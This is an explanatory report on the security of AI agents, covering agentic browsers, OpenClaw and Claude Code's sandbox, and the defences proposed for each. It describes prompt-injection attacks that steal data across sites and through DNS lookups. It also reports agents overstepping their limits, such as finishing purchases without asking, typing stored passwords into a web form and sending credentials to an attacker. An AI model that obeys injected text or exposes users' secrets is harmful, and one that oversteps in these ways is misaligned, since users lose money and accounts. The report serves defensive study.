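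Sometimes the local program cooperates with the website. In June 2025, researchers revealed that Android apps from Meta and the Russian company Yandex had been listening on users' phones for messages from the companies' tracking scripts, which many websites include. This let the companies link people's web browsing to their apps, even in private browsing mode. Both companies stopped soon after the disclosure.

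Chrome's developers first tried to make the local program approve each connection. According to van Ieperen, this caused compatibility problems, and it would not have stopped Meta or Yandex, whose apps would have approved the connections. WICG's *Local Network Access*, a draft standard, sets out the newer approach, which divides addresses into the user's own machine, the local network and the public internet. When a page from a public address tries to connect to either of the others, the browser asks the user for permission. The browser checks the numerical address it has actually reached for every new connection, so changing the address a name refers to no longer gets around the rule.

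Chromium's *Intent to Extend Experiment* lists Chrome 142, released in October 2025, as the first version with the prompt. According to the software company Visualware, Chrome 147 extended the prompt to WebSockets (lasting two-way connections) in April 2026.

Even with the prompt, local programs still need to check who is contacting them. WICG warns that router makers must still defend against forged requests. A permission can also stay valid when the user takes a laptop to a different network, where the same address may belong to another device. The prompt applies only to web pages, so a command that an agent runs on the laptop can contact local programs without triggering it.

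It also depends on users understanding the question. Northwestern University, which uses a helper program called Duo Desktop as part of logging in, tells people to click "Allow" when Chrome asks (*Duo Desktop*). The advice is correct, but it gets people used to approving requests. Van Ieperen used an automated program to visit 45,000 websites and found many that contacted local addresses, mostly because of bot-detection scripts, developers' mistakes or attempts to reach an installed app. Prompts from sites like these could teach people to accept every request, as Dean and colleagues had feared with HotJava.

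### An actor that belongs to one site

The same-origin policy assumes that the actor is a script belonging to one site, so the browser can decide what the script may read by checking where its page came from. Browser makers also tried to track the data itself. Navigator 3.0 included data tainting, but Netscape disabled it in Communicator 4 in favour of signed scripts. Barth writes that such approaches proved difficult to implement at the time.

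The policy doesn't restrict the user, who can read a bank balance in one tab and type it into another. An agent that operates the browser for someone can also carry data between sites. In the invoice errand, it reads an email on one site and fills in a form on another. If the email contains a prompt injection, there may be no script for a content security policy to block. The browser sends the session cookie because the agent opened the supplier's site directly, and the request token is valid because the agent is using the real form. Site Isolation keeps the two sites in separate processes, but the agent receives the contents of both. Applying the policy to agents therefore requires deciding which origin an agent has after it has read pages from two.

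## Browser agents that use the user's logins

An agentic browser is a browser with a built-in agent that can work across the user's sites. OpenAI released one, ChatGPT Atlas, in October 2025. Google added a similar agent to Chrome in January 2026, according to Bloomberg's *Google Chrome’s AI Agent Can Now Browse Web on Behalf of Users* (2026).

### Why the browser's walls don't hold the agent

*What It Is, Not What It Says* (Iqbal, 2026) describes two ways for an agent to see a page. The agent loop can send the model a screenshot, and the model replies with the coordinates to click. Or the loop can send text taken from the page's code, with each button and field numbered, and the model replies with the number of the one to use. Both formats lose the boundaries that the browser enforces. If a page shows an advertisement in a frame, the same-origin policy stops the advertiser's script from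 reading the rest of the page. But the model receives the advertisement's words next to the page's own and can't reliably tell them apart.

The agent can also act on any site where the user is logged in, because the browser attaches the user's cookies to the agent's requests. Browsers also rely on a person for smaller safeguards, such as opening pop-ups only after a click, asking before a site uses the camera, and showing the site's address. These protect the user much less when nobody is looking at the page. Iqbal cites a test in which researchers asked Comet, a browser from the search company Perplexity, to buy a watch from a fake Walmart shop. In some runs, Comet filled in the saved address and card details and completed the purchase without asking.

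Browser makers can't simply forbid agents from moving data between sites, because users want them to do it. *Site Isolation is Dead*, by Lee, Keum and colleagues, gives the example of a request to summarise an article in one tab and send the summary through Gmail in another.

### The Trail of Bits audit

The security company Trail of Bits tested several agentic browsers and published its findings in January 2026. Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* doesn't name the products, because their makers declined to coordinate the disclosure. It divides an agentic browser's surroundings into four trust zones:

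- the chat context, which holds the agent loop and the conversation history on the user's machine
- third-party servers, mainly the ones that run the model
- browsing origins, meaning the websites where the user has private data, each of them a separate zone
- the external network, which includes attackers' pages and files

Each tool that the agent can use moves data between zones. The auditors sort these movements into four kinds:

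| Trail of Bits' label | Where the data goes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| INJECTION | From the external network into the chat | The agent opens a stranger's web page or PDF |
| CTX_IN | From the user's websites into the chat, and on to the model's host | The agent reads the user's mailbox |
| REV_CTX_IN | From the chat into the user's websites | The agent logs the user in somewhere |
| CTX_OUT | From the chat to the external network | The agent opens an address that contains data from the chat |

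Injection alone can only mislead. The auditors used a text file posted on GitHub to make an agent assert that Yuri Gagarin was the first man on the Moon. Injection combined with CTX_OUT leaks whatever is in the conversation, which may not be sensitive. Adding CTX_IN makes the attack much worse, because the injected text can then make the agent fetch private data from any site where the user is logged in and send it out. An agent that pays invoices is exposed to all three, since it must read strangers' emails, look at the user's accounts and open web addresses.

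The auditors combined injection with REV_CTX_IN to make an agent quietly log the user in to an attacker-controlled account, where the user might then enter private information.

Some of the browsers restricted which sites the agent could contact, on the assumption that data couldn't leak through an approved domain. The auditors still got data out through DNS lookups and search queries. Java applets had already leaked data through DNS lookups in 1996.

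Many agentic browsers also run on versions of Chromium, the open-source base of Chrome, that are weeks or months behind on security patches. Site Isolation should limit the harm if a hostile page exploits an old bug and takes over its renderer process. Lee and colleagues tested this protection in two open-source agentic browsers and seven browser extensions. In all nine, a compromised process could send the agent instructions that appeared to come from the user, or read stored data such as past conversations. The developers had assumed that any message reaching the agent's part of the program was genuine. The researchers recommend checking where each instruction came from, an ordinary software fix that doesn't depend on the model.

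### Seven browsers tested in early 2026

*Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy* (Roesner and Kohlbrenner, 2026), a paper from the University of Washington, tested what the agents in named products could see and do. The researchers put a different fact about a fictional Alice in each part of the test pages. The main page said that she liked cats, and a frame from another domain said that she liked horses. They then asked each agent which animals Alice liked. An answer that included horses showed that the agent had read the frame from the other domain. If an agent failed or refused, they tried at least three more times in fresh chats.

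A theft needs an agent that can read another site's content and also put it somewhere the attacker can see. Four of the seven browsers met both conditions:

| Browser | Read a frame from another site | Typed into a page at the user's request |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Atlas (Agent Mode) | Yes | Yes |
| Chrome with Gemini | Yes | Yes |
| Claude for Chrome | Yes | Yes |
| Perplexity Comet | Yes | Yes, except passwords |
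| Brave Leo | No | No |
| Edge with Copilot | No | No |
| Firefox AI Mode | No | No |

The researchers carried out the full theft only on Atlas. Their test page embedded a page from another domain. When the user asked for a summary, text on the outer page got the agent to copy the embedded page's contents into a form that the outer page's owner could read. The same-origin policy was working throughout, but it restricted only the page's scripts. The theft also worked in reverse, with the embedded page taking content from the outer page. That version is more worrying because many sites with private data refuse to load in another site's frame, while ordinary pages routinely load advertisements in frames.

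OpenAI declined the report because the demonstration used a simplified injection. The other three browsers had refused a basic request to follow a page's instructions, and Roesner and Kohlbrenner did not look for a cleverer injection. In all four browsers, the protection between websites depended on the model resisting injection, because nothing in the browser's design would have stopped the theft once an injection succeeded.

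Firefox did best because its agent received little data. When the user clicks a button to summarise the page, Firefox writes a prompt, visible in the chat, that contains the main page's text but not the contents of any frames. The agent can't click, type or look at other tabs, so even a successful injection couldn't make it take another site's data or enter that data in a form. Firefox's agent could summarise the invoice email, but the user would have to finish the errand. The University of Washington's news release calls Firefox both the least risky browser tested and the most limited.

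In a public FAQ, Roesner and Kohlbrenner warn most strongly about Claude for Chrome, a browser extension that can insert its own JavaScript into any page. When they tested it with a setting that let it act without asking, it still asked for confirmation before following a page's instructions.

The results describe products as they were in January and February 2026. OpenAI scheduled Atlas to stop working on 9 August and moved its browsing functions into ChatGPT and Codex, which the study did not cover.

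A later benchmark, *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), partly addresses OpenAI's objection. Agents handled private data on one imitation website and then visited another that contained an injection. Atlas, running the newer GPT-5.5, wrote the exact private data into the second site in 99 of 150 runs across all pairs of sites. The attacks were handwritten and fairly simple, so a determined attacker might do better.

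The same team found that private data can leak without an attacker. They asked BrowserOS, an open-source agentic browser, to summarise a page and post the summary on it. When the page had a frame containing private data from another site, the agent copied the data every time. They saw no such leaks when the two sites were on separate pages and neither contained an injection.

### Counting origins

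Trail of Bits recommends extending the same-origin policy to agents. Under its proposal, the browser keeps a list of the origins that have contributed to a chat. Every page the agent loads and every attachment goes on the list, and each file counts as an origin of its own. The number of origins then decides which requests the agent may make:

1. With no origins on the list, the agent may contact any site.
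2. With one, it may contact only that site.
3. With two or more, it may not make any requests, because nobody can tell which origin influenced the model's output.

In the invoice errand, the list is empty when the user asks the agent to pay, so the agent is allowed to open the mail site. That puts one origin on the list. The agent can now search the mailbox and open the email, but it can't go to the supplier's site. If the invoice is a PDF, opening it adds a second origin and blocks all further requests, including those to the mail site. Opening the purchase record on the laptop has the same effect.

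The rule therefore blocks the errand as a single task, but the user could split it across two chats. In the first, they would attach the invoice and the purchase record, and the agent would compare them without contacting anyone. In the second, they would type in the invoice number and the amount, and send the agent to the supplier's site. Even this fails if payment happens on another host, such as `pay.supplier.example`, which counts as a separate origin. The rule would also block price comparisons across shops and most bookings that involve more than one website. Web search would work only at the start of a chat, because results mix text from many sources.

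The actions the rule still allows are fairly safe, but data can leak even within a single origin. An instruction injected into the invoice email could make the agent forward the rest of the mailbox, and the rule would allow it because sending mail involves only the mail site. Trail of Bits demonstrated the same problem on Instagram, where a direct message made the agent reveal other messages and contacts. The applets' home-server rule had a similar gap when the home server also handled email.

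Wang and colleagues tried to make the rule more precise with SOPGuard, a system that labels each piece of data with the sites it came from. When the agent writes something new, such as a summary, SOPGuard has the model list the earlier pieces it used and copies their labels to the new text. Before the agent types text into a page, SOPGuard compares the text's labels with the page's origin and prompts the user about any mismatch.

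On its own benchmark, SOPGuard reduced leaks to zero and made tasks 2–6% slower. Labelling everything with every site in the history, a rule close to Trail of Bits', would have raised many false alarms. But SOPGuard relies on the model to identify the sources of its own text, and attacks aimed at this step leaked slightly more data. To be complete, SOPGuard would also have to check the addresses the agent opens, since Trail of Bits leaked data that way.

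SOPGuard would let the invoice errand continue after showing the user a warning and getting approval to send data from the mail site to the supplier's site. The user would expect that transfer and probably approve it. If the agent then copied the wrong email into the supplier's form, the warning would list the same two sites.

### Chrome's origin sets and action reviewer

Google's design allows several sites in one task but tries to limit them to those the task needs. Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, gives the company's account of how it works:

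1. The planning model proposes a site. A separate gating function, which never sees web content, decides whether the site is relevant to what the user asked for.
2. An approved site goes into one of two sets. The agent may only read the sites in the first, and may also click and type on those in the second.
3. If a page contains a frame from a site in neither set, Chrome removes the frame before the model sees the page.
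4. A second model, the User Alignment Critic, reviews each action the planner proposes and rejects any that don't serve the user's goal. It sees a description of the action but not the page, so that text on the page can't address it directly.
5. Chrome asks the user before the agent opens a site on a list of sensitive ones, such as banks, and before it signs in with a saved password. The agent also tries to stop before a purchase, a payment or a message.

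Parker says the first version tracked only the second set. This may explain why Roesner and Kohlbrenner, testing a few weeks later, found that Chrome's agent did read a frame from another domain. The gating function may also have classified the frame as relevant, because their question was about the whole page.

For the invoice errand, the gating function should approve the mail site and the supplier's site. Ideally, the mail site would be read-only so the agent couldn't forward anything. But an agent usually has to click to open an email, so the mail site may need to go in the second set. The agent reads the invoice, the user shares the purchase record, and the critic approves the visit to the supplier's site. Chrome prompts the user before using the saved password, which the model never receives. The agent then fills in the form and stops for the user to approve the payment.

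If the invoice contained an injection telling the agent to open the user's bank or send data to an unknown site, the gating function and the critic could each block the action. They are much less useful against false information that fits the task. Suppose the email gives an inflated amount and the agent fails to check it against the purchase record. The payment matches the user's request, and the critic can't check the amount because it can't see the invoice, so the user has to notice the error on the confirmation screen. The design also lets data move from any site the agent may read to any site it may write to, so an injection on the supplier's site could still instruct the agent to enter details from the mailbox there.

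Chrome's rules block much less work than counting origins does, but they rule out paying invoices unattended. Berschadski (2026), in *Future Mode Part 2*, suggests finance teams could have the agent log in to several billing platforms, then collect and reconcile PDF invoices. This fits the design because it involves reading and comparing. According to the same post, the agent stops before submitting a financial transaction, so someone paying thirty invoices would have to return thirty times. The gating function might also refuse a legitimate site the user never mentioned, such as a payment company the supplier uses.

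### Hostile text on a permitted site

Both repairs treat all content from one origin alike, but an honest shop's pages include reviews by strangers, and the mail site's pages consist largely of other people's text. *Prismata* (Villa and Tan, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to order the best-reviewed bow tie from a shop. One review contains an injected instruction to post the user's card details as a reply. Neither repair would stop this attack, because the injection and the reply are on the same site.

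Their system, Prismata, has a model judge each button separately, looking only at the user's task, the button and the parts of the page that enclose it, so a review elsewhere on the page can't influence the decision. Prismata then disables buttons that the task doesn't need, removes text by outsiders where possible and makes the rest read-only. In their main tests, it cut the attack success rate from 85.5% to 0.7%, but the agent completed 26.6% of ordinary tasks, compared with 29.9% without it. Prismata doesn't protect against a fake review that only praises a bad product. In the invoice errand, it would have to leave the supplier's email readable, including any false statement in it.

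Iqbal identifies a related gap in Chrome's filter. Chrome hides frames from unrelated sites, but third-party scripts often write directly into the main page, and the browser treats whatever they write as the site's own. On 1,270 real pages, 58.7% of third-party elements were added this way. Iqbal's system, INTACT, records which script wrote each element and shows the model one element at a time, so an advertisement can't affect what the agent does with the payment button. In tests on 1,091 pages, 12.8% of attacks got past INTACT's planner, compared with 73.1% for an ordinary planner. The attacks that got past INTACT's planner could at most produce a request for the user's consent. The isolation disrupted 3.7% of tasks and slowed the agent.

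Some information can leak without any hostile text. *AgentTell* (2026) measures how much a website can infer about a user's data on other sites from the choices an agent makes. For example, if an agent has read the user's bank balance and then opens only the cheapest offers in a shop, the shop may learn something about the balance. Labels on typed text would not catch this, because the agent never types the balance.

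### Would moving the browser to a server help?

The flaw described in this section comes from one agent having access to several logged-in sites, which can happen on any machine. A browser on a provider's machine still can't read files on the user's laptop or change the settings of the router at home.

One of Trail of Bits' short-term suggestions is to give the agent a separate browser without the user's cookies. Like a cloud browser with no logins, this is safer because a hijacked agent has no private accounts to read. But the agent also can't open the mailbox or pay the supplier. When a task requires a login, Trail of Bits suggests asking the user to log in again inside the separate browser. Once the user has logged in to both the mail site and the supplier's site there, an injection in the email can again reach the supplier's account.

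Hosted products do keep such logins. According to OpenAI's documentation, quoted in *Where Does an Agent's Browser Live* (2026), ChatGPT's cloud browser has its own cookies and signed-in sessions. Roesner and Kohlbrenner did not test agents built mainly for automation, such as Google's now discontinued Project Mariner, but they write that such agents share many of the same weaknesses because they act with the user's authority.

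Keeping the logins in separate browsers would help more than moving them between a laptop and a server. One browser could hold only the mail login and pass on an invoice number and an amount. A second could hold only the supplier's login and use those two values to pay. An injection in the email could still falsify the amount, but a program that accepts only two numbers would not pass on the injected instructions. Both browsers could run on a laptop or on a server.

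## OpenClaw: a personal agent with the user's full privileges

OpenClaw can give one program on one machine access to everything in the invoice errand, including the mail login, the supplier's login and the purchase record. It started as an open-source project in November 2025 and was called Clawdbot and Moltbot in its first months. Its creator, Peter Steinberger, works at OpenAI. According to OpenClaw's FAQ, an independent non-profit foundation with no product to sell looks after the project, and OpenAI is one of several donors.

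### How OpenClaw works

The main program, the Gateway, runs all the time on the user's computer or on a server that the user rents. It holds the agent's settings, its credentials and its connections to chat apps such as WhatsApp, Telegram and Slack. Someone away from their desk could run the invoice errand like this:

1. The user sends the agent a Telegram message asking it to pay the supplier's invoice.
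2. The Gateway checks who sent the message and passes it to a language model, which may run on a company's servers or on the user's own hardware.
3. The model asks for tools, and the Gateway runs them. They can read the mailbox and the purchase record, run commands and fill in forms in a browser.
4. The Gateway reports the result in the Telegram chat.

The agent can also work on a schedule, for example by summarising the inbox every morning. Users can extend it with skills, which are add-ons containing instructions for the model and scripts for it to run.

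### The makers' case for running it yourself

OpenClaw presents the Gateway as a way to have a capable assistant "without handing your workflows to a hosted SaaS" (software run on a vendor's servers). The user's working files and conversation history stay on a machine the user chose. The agent can open the purchase record where it is stored, without an upload. The user can also inspect the source code and switch between model companies. By default, the Gateway contacts the foundation only for a daily update check, which sends the software version and the type of computer but no prompts or keys.

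This is a good argument about where data is stored, but prompts still go to whoever hosts the model, and messages pass through the company that runs the chat app. *Phishing the agent* (Kirk and Daly, 2026), from the identity company Okta, describes a test in which OpenClaw asked for the user's login to the social network X in a Telegram chat. Chats with Telegram bots aren't end-to-end encrypted, so Telegram could have read the password.

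Running the model on the user's own hardware would keep prompts private from the provider. But a model small enough for a laptop will probably resist prompt injection less well than the best hosted models, which would leave the user more exposed to hostile emails.

### Defaults and safeguards

Most of OpenClaw's default safeguards control who can give the agent orders. OpenClaw's *Security* explains that, on an ordinary installation, the Gateway accepts connections only from the same machine. On most chat apps, a stranger who messages the agent gets a pairing code, and the Gateway doesn't process the message. Group chats have to be on a list, and members usually have to mention the agent by name. But the ready-made container versions accept outside connections by default, and a few workplace chat apps trust every member of the workspace. A built-in audit command warns users about risky settings.

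The default settings do much less to limit what the agent can do once it receives an order. OpenClaw's *Security trust model* states that commands run on the user's machine without approval prompts, and calls this "intentional UX, not a vulnerability by itself." OpenClaw has a sandbox, but *The trust boundary* says it is off by default. If the user turns it on, commands run in a container that normally has no network access and can't change its own system files. The Gateway and its credentials stay outside the container.

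In its trust model, the project also advises users to assume that the model "can be manipulated" and to limit the damage it can do. In a default installation, however, a successful injection can reach anything in the user's account. Pairing codes don't protect the invoice errand because the supplier's email arrives through a mailbox the user connected on purpose. The project doesn't count prompt injection as a vulnerability unless it also gets past a policy, a login check or a sandbox. That is reasonable for a flaw its developers can't fix, but it leaves users to limit what an injection can reach.

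OpenClaw's *Secrets, storage, and logs* tells users to assume that any file in the program's folder may contain secrets. The folder holds chat credentials, keys for model services and session transcripts, which can include passwords the user pasted into a chat. File permissions keep out other users of the computer, but not programs that run under the same account, including the agent's own commands.

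A user can instead keep keys in a password manager and put references to them in the settings. The Gateway looks up the keys when it starts. This doesn't cover tokens that renew automatically. OpenClaw warns that the agent can still read any plaintext copy left on the disk, such as an old backup of the settings.

### The source-code audit

OpenClaw's safeguards also depend on the program being free of serious bugs. Between 31 January and 15 May 2026, the project published 602 security advisories. Zhang and colleagues recovered the faulty code behind 446 of them. They mention a similar agent called Nanobot but tested only OpenClaw. Of the 446 flaws, 12 had a rating of critical, 134 high, 250 medium and 50 low. These were some of the most common kinds:

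| Kind of flaw | Number | Assumption that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Authorisation bypass | 77 | The permission check covers every way of making a request |
| Path traversal | 31 | A file path stays inside the permitted folder |
| Command injection | 30 | Text placed in a command remains data |
| Server-side request forgery | 20 | A web address supplied to the program is safe to fetch |
| Missing authorisation | 18 | Whoever makes a request has the right to make it |
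| Symlink following | 15 | A file name doesn't redirect to a file somewhere else |

These are ordinary programming errors, and a better model wouldn't remove them. In one case, the program copied a project folder's name into the agent's standing instructions without checking it, so whoever named the folder could influence the agent. Zhang and colleagues also note that a permission check is useless if the program carries out the action before the check.

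They then tested whether automatic tools could find such flaws. They wrote search rules based on the 229 older advisories and tested them on the 217 newer ones. Two widely used code scanners, Semgrep and CodeQL, detected 21.7% and 13.8% of the newer flaws with their standard rules. Adding the new rules raised these rates to 66.8% and 75.1%. The test was lenient, because a flaw counted as detected if the scanner flagged anything in a file that the repair had changed.

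The new rules produced more than 7,000 warnings on the 5 June 2026 version of OpenClaw. A reviewer checked 50 and judged 6 to be real matches. The audit is therefore good evidence of the kinds of mistakes OpenClaw's developers made, but not of how many remain. The number of advisories is also a poor basis for comparing OpenClaw with closed products, because their makers can fix flaws without publishing them.

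### The stolen Gateway token

The best-known flaw, CVE-2026-25253, was in the web page for managing the Gateway. The page stored a token that proved the user's identity. It also accepted a Gateway address from the link that opened it, without checking that the address belonged to the user. According to GitLab's *CVE-2026-25253* (2026), a malicious link could therefore make the page send the token to an attacker, who could use it to change the Gateway's settings and run commands on the victim's machine.

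Limiting the Gateway to local connections didn't stop the attack, because the victim's own browser made the connection that leaked the token. Turning on the sandbox would have offered little protection either, since the token also let the attacker control the sandbox settings.

The flaw affected every version before 2026.1.29, which fixed it in late January 2026. The University of Toronto's *OpenClaw vulnerability notification* found no confirmed widespread exploitation, but *PT-2026-5584*, an entry in the security company Positive Technologies' database, reports active attacks. Both could be right if the attacks were few. Positive Technologies also advises replacing any exposed credentials, because an attacker who has already copied them can still use them after the program is updated.

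GitLab's *GHSA-grc3-2j34-p6gm* (2026) describes a related mistake that came to light in July. OpenClaw again used an address without checking where it came from, so one feature could send the Gateway's credentials to an address on the user's own machine that the model had chosen. This was probably harder to exploit, since an attacker would need a program listening at that address.

### Skills that leak credentials

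Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills*, studied how often skills expose credentials. The researchers took a random tenth of the 170,226 skills on SkillsMP, a large marketplace, as it stood on 12 February 2026. They examined these 17,022 skills in three stages:

1. They searched the instructions and code for signs of risky credential handling, which left 3,156 candidates.
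2. They ran each candidate in a container with fake credentials, three times on a normal task and three times with hostile text in the material it had to read. This left 1,427 skills that had done something suspicious.
3. Three of the researchers compared each skill's behaviour with what its description promised.

Of the skills sampled, 520 (3.1%) had confirmed problems. In 437 of these, the developer had been careless, and the other 83 were malicious.

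Leftover debugging code accounted for 1,007 of the 1,371 issues in the careless skills. Developers often print a token while testing a program, and many forgot to remove those lines before publishing. An ordinary program would show the token only on the user's screen, but an agent also sends it to the model's host and keeps it in the conversation, where a later prompt injection can extract it.

Developers had written credentials into 107 skills. The main victim is often the developer, whose key anyone can copy. The developer has to cancel the key as well as delete it, because more than 50 independent copies of the affected projects still contained the credentials.

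One malicious skill offered weather forecasts while its script sent the user's credential file to an attacker. A scanner that checks only code can't detect that a weather skill has no reason to read that file. In 76.3% of the affected skills, the researchers had to consider the description and the code together to find the leak.

The study is only indirect evidence about OpenClaw, because Chen and colleagues ran the skills in Claude Code and didn't sample ClawHub, the marketplace for OpenClaw users. The 3.1% is probably too low for SkillsMP, since the first search dropped every skill without the expected keywords. But every skill counts equally in that figure, no matter how many people install it, so it doesn't show how many users lost anything. After the researchers reported their findings, the marketplace removed all 83 malicious skills, and developers fixed 91.6% of the cases with a built-in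 credential.

### The agent that typed its passwords into a form

An agent can also give away credentials without a faulty skill or a hostile instruction. Kirk and Daly built a website for an imaginary pie shop and asked an OpenClaw agent to complete the enquiry form. The agent filled the email field with everything in its credential store, including a password, an API key and an access token for GitHub. Its standing instructions mentioned a tool for managing credentials, but nobody had asked it to reveal credentials.

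The agent was running on dolphin-mistral:7b, a small model whose developers deliberately left out the usual safety restrictions. The result is weak evidence of how often a leading model would do this, but it shows that OpenClaw itself had no safeguard to keep the credentials out of the form.

Kirk and Daly also tested stronger models, assuming an attacker had taken over the user's Telegram account. An agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.5 sent the attacker a Wi-Fi password from the Mac's built-in password store. The user had chosen "always allow" for that item, so the Mac didn't prompt for permission again. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the agent agreed that showing an access token in the chat would be unsafe, but after a restart it no longer remembered that the token was on the screen and sent a screenshot showing it.

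In other tests, Claude models noticed the danger and refused. These are individual demonstrations, so they don't give a failure rate, and Okta has a commercial interest because it sells software for controlling agents' access. But the tests support Okta's main recommendation to keep secrets out of the agent's reach, which Anthropic also recommends.

### Ordinary theft from developers' machines

Attackers were stealing credentials from developers' computers before OpenClaw existed. In August 2025, they published altered versions of Nx, a popular tool for building software, on npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages. When a developer installed one, a script searched the computer for access tokens, keys and cryptocurrency wallets, and posted what it found in a public repository on the victim's GitHub account. The script needed only the permissions of the user who installed the package,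 which OpenClaw also has by default.

The script also looked for AI coding agents on the computer and used them in the search, with their permission prompts turned off. The agents made the search easier, but any program could already read the secrets. OpenClaw adds to this older problem because it gathers logins for mail, chat and other services in one known folder. It also reads text from strangers all day, so an attacker doesn't have to persuade anyone to install something.

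### Running locally and running without a sandbox

Some of these harms occur because OpenClaw runs on the user's own machine, and others because it runs there without a sandbox. The remedies are different:

| Harm | A sandbox on the same machine | Moving the agent to a server |
|---|---|---|
| An injected command reads the user's tax returns | Prevents it if the sandbox excludes that folder | Prevents it unless the user uploads the files |
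| Malware on the laptop copies the agent's keys and transcripts | Doesn't help, because the malware runs outside the sandbox | Takes the files off the laptop, but the malware can still use the login to the hosted agent |
| A web page steals the token that controls the agent | Doesn't help if the token can change the sandbox settings | Protects the laptop, but the attacker may still control the hosted agent |
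| A skill prints a token, or the agent types a password into the wrong form | Helps only if the credential stays outside the sandbox | Helps only if the credential stays outside the execution environment |

The laptop malware is the clearest harm of running the agent locally. OpenClaw's default settings put the tax returns at risk, but a user can fix that without giving up local control. The leaks through skills and forms happen wherever the agent can read the credential itself, so the choice of machine makes little difference to them.

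OpenClaw supports some setups between running the agent on a personal laptop and hosting it fully. The Gateway can send coding work to a temporary cloud machine, which receives credentials that expire after ten minutes, while the long-lived keys stay with the Gateway. For an agent that a company's staff share, OpenClaw recommends a dedicated machine or container with its own browser profile and accounts, and no personal logins.

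A private user could do much the same by running the agent on a spare computer that holds only the purchase records. An agent following instructions injected through an invoice could then no longer reach the tax returns or the logins saved in the user's everyday browser. But it would still need access to the mailbox and the supplier's site, so those instructions could still lead it to make a wrong payment.

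## Claude Code and Cowork: sandboxes on the user's machine

A spare computer keeps an agent away from the user's other files, but most people want the agent on the computer they already use. Anthropic has built two products for them. Claude Code, a coding agent, can run its commands in a sandbox enforced by the operating system. Claude Cowork, an agent for general office work, came with a virtual machine for running its commands. In May 2026, Anthropic described both designs and several ways they had failed. This is the company's own account, but outside researchers have also reported some of the failures.

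### Approval prompts

Claude Code started without a sandbox. It could read files freely but asked the user before changing a file, running a command or using the network. Anthropic thought this was workable because most users were developers. They could read commands, knew which ones delete files, and already installed strangers' code several times a week.

Within weeks, Anthropic saw approval fatigue, in which people stop reading approval prompts because there are so many. Its usage data showed that users approved about 93% of prompts. In 1996, Dean and colleagues had predicted the same problem with HotJava's prompts.

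That figure alone doesn't prove carelessness, because an agent that mostly proposes sensible commands should get most of them approved. Later figures are more informative. Vonk (2026), in *Auto mode becomes the default in Claude Code*, reports Anthropic's data from August: users approved 97% of permission prompts, often very quickly, but rejected 39% of Claude's plans. People evidently do use their judgement when reviewing a whole piece of work. Still, the two rates aren't directly comparable, since a user may reject a plan just because they want something built differently.

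In the invoice errand, an agent might ask the user twenty times for permission to open a file or run a calculation before it asks for permission to pay. By then, the user may be clicking "approve" out of habit.

Anthropic also found that experienced users approved actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but interrupted the agent more often. They had stopped checking each step and were watching for signs that the agent had gone off course. This only works if the user notices the problem in time, which gets harder as commands grow longer or several agents run at once. It also suits coding better than making payments, because a developer can usually undo a bad edit.

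Anthropic has since replaced many of the prompts with auto mode, in which a second model reviews actions in the user's place and classifies them as acceptable or unacceptable. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) presents this as a middle course between a sandbox, which is safe but needs configuring for each new capability, and switching off all prompts, which is unsafe in most situations. According to Anthropic, the second model catches about 83% of overeager actions, meaning ones that go beyond what the user asked for, and blocks about 0.4% of harmless commands.

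Vonk reports that auto mode became the default for individual and team subscribers on 14 August 2026. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* now lists it as the built-in starting mode for terminal sessions, so new users no longer start by approving each step.

### Claude Code's sandbox

The sandbox, which Anthropic introduced in October 2025, limits what a command can reach whether or not anyone has reviewed it. When the model asks to run a command, the following happens:

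1. Claude Code starts the command inside an isolation feature of the operating system, called Seatbelt on macOS and bubblewrap on Linux. Any program that the command starts is inside too.
2. The command can write to the project folder, a temporary folder and any folders the user has added. The operating system blocks writes elsewhere.
3. The command has no direct route to the network. It has to go through a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that passes on its traffic.
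4. The proxy compares the name of the requested host with a list of allowed domains. The list starts empty. In manual mode, the user decides about each new domain, and in auto mode the classifier does.

Anthropic's launch announcement, *Beyond permission prompts*, explains why the limits on files and on the network depend on each other. Without network limits, a hijacked agent could send out the user's login keys, and without file limits, it could escape the sandbox and then use the network freely.

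The announcement also reports that the sandbox reduced permission prompts by 84% in Anthropic's internal use. The reduction comes from letting commands inside the sandbox run without approval, so a user who chooses the stricter setting still sees the prompts. The figure doesn't measure how many attacks the sandbox stopped, or whether people read the remaining prompts more carefully, as hoped. Those prompts are more informative because they appear only when a command tries to reach outside the sandbox.

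The protection has large gaps by default. As of October 2026, according to Anthropic's documentation, the sandbox is off until the user turns it on, and on Windows it is available only inside the built-in Linux system. It covers only shell commands. Claude's own tools for reading and editing files run outside it, as do plug-ins on the user's machine and hooks (commands that Claude Code runs automatically at set moments). If the sandbox can't start, Claude Code runs commands without it unless the user has chosen otherwise. If a command fails inside the sandbox, Claude may ask to run it again outside.

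For these reasons, Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* advises against relying on the command sandbox alone for unattended work. The alternative is to run all of Claude Code inside a container, a virtual machine or Anthropic's open-source sandbox program, which also confines its file tools and plug-ins.

By default, a sandboxed command can read almost the entire computer, including files that hold passwords and keys. Anthropic supplies no list of such files, so the user has to name each one and either block it or have Claude Code mask it. With masking, the command sees a placeholder, and the proxy substitutes the real value in requests to permitted hosts, so the command can use the credential without being able to print or copy it. But the proxy has to decrypt the traffic to do this. On a Mac, Claude Code blocks a file marked for masking instead of supplying a placeholder.

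The project folder is another weak point, because programs outside the sandbox read files there. In July 2026, security researchers found that trusted programs outside the sandboxes of four other coding tools would run files that an agent had written inside, according to The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents’ sandboxes without ever breaking them*. Claude Code's sandbox has a list of files that it blocks from being changed, which covers its own settings and certain settings of code editors and of Git, the version-control program, but the list doesn't protect files that were left off it.

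### Cowork's virtual machine

Cowork's typical user is an office worker who can't judge a shell command, so Anthropic wanted a boundary that didn't depend on the user's answers to permission prompts. The first version of Cowork ran entirely inside a virtual machine on the user's computer, using the hypervisor built into macOS or Windows. The virtual machine had its own Linux system and files, and it could access only the host folder the user had chosen to share and Claude's settings folder. Anthropic offers three levels of access to a shared folder: read only, read and write, or read and write without deleting.

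The user's credentials stay in the host's keychain, the operating system's store for passwords. The virtual machine receives a single-session token with narrower permissions, and revoking that token doesn't affect the user's own login.

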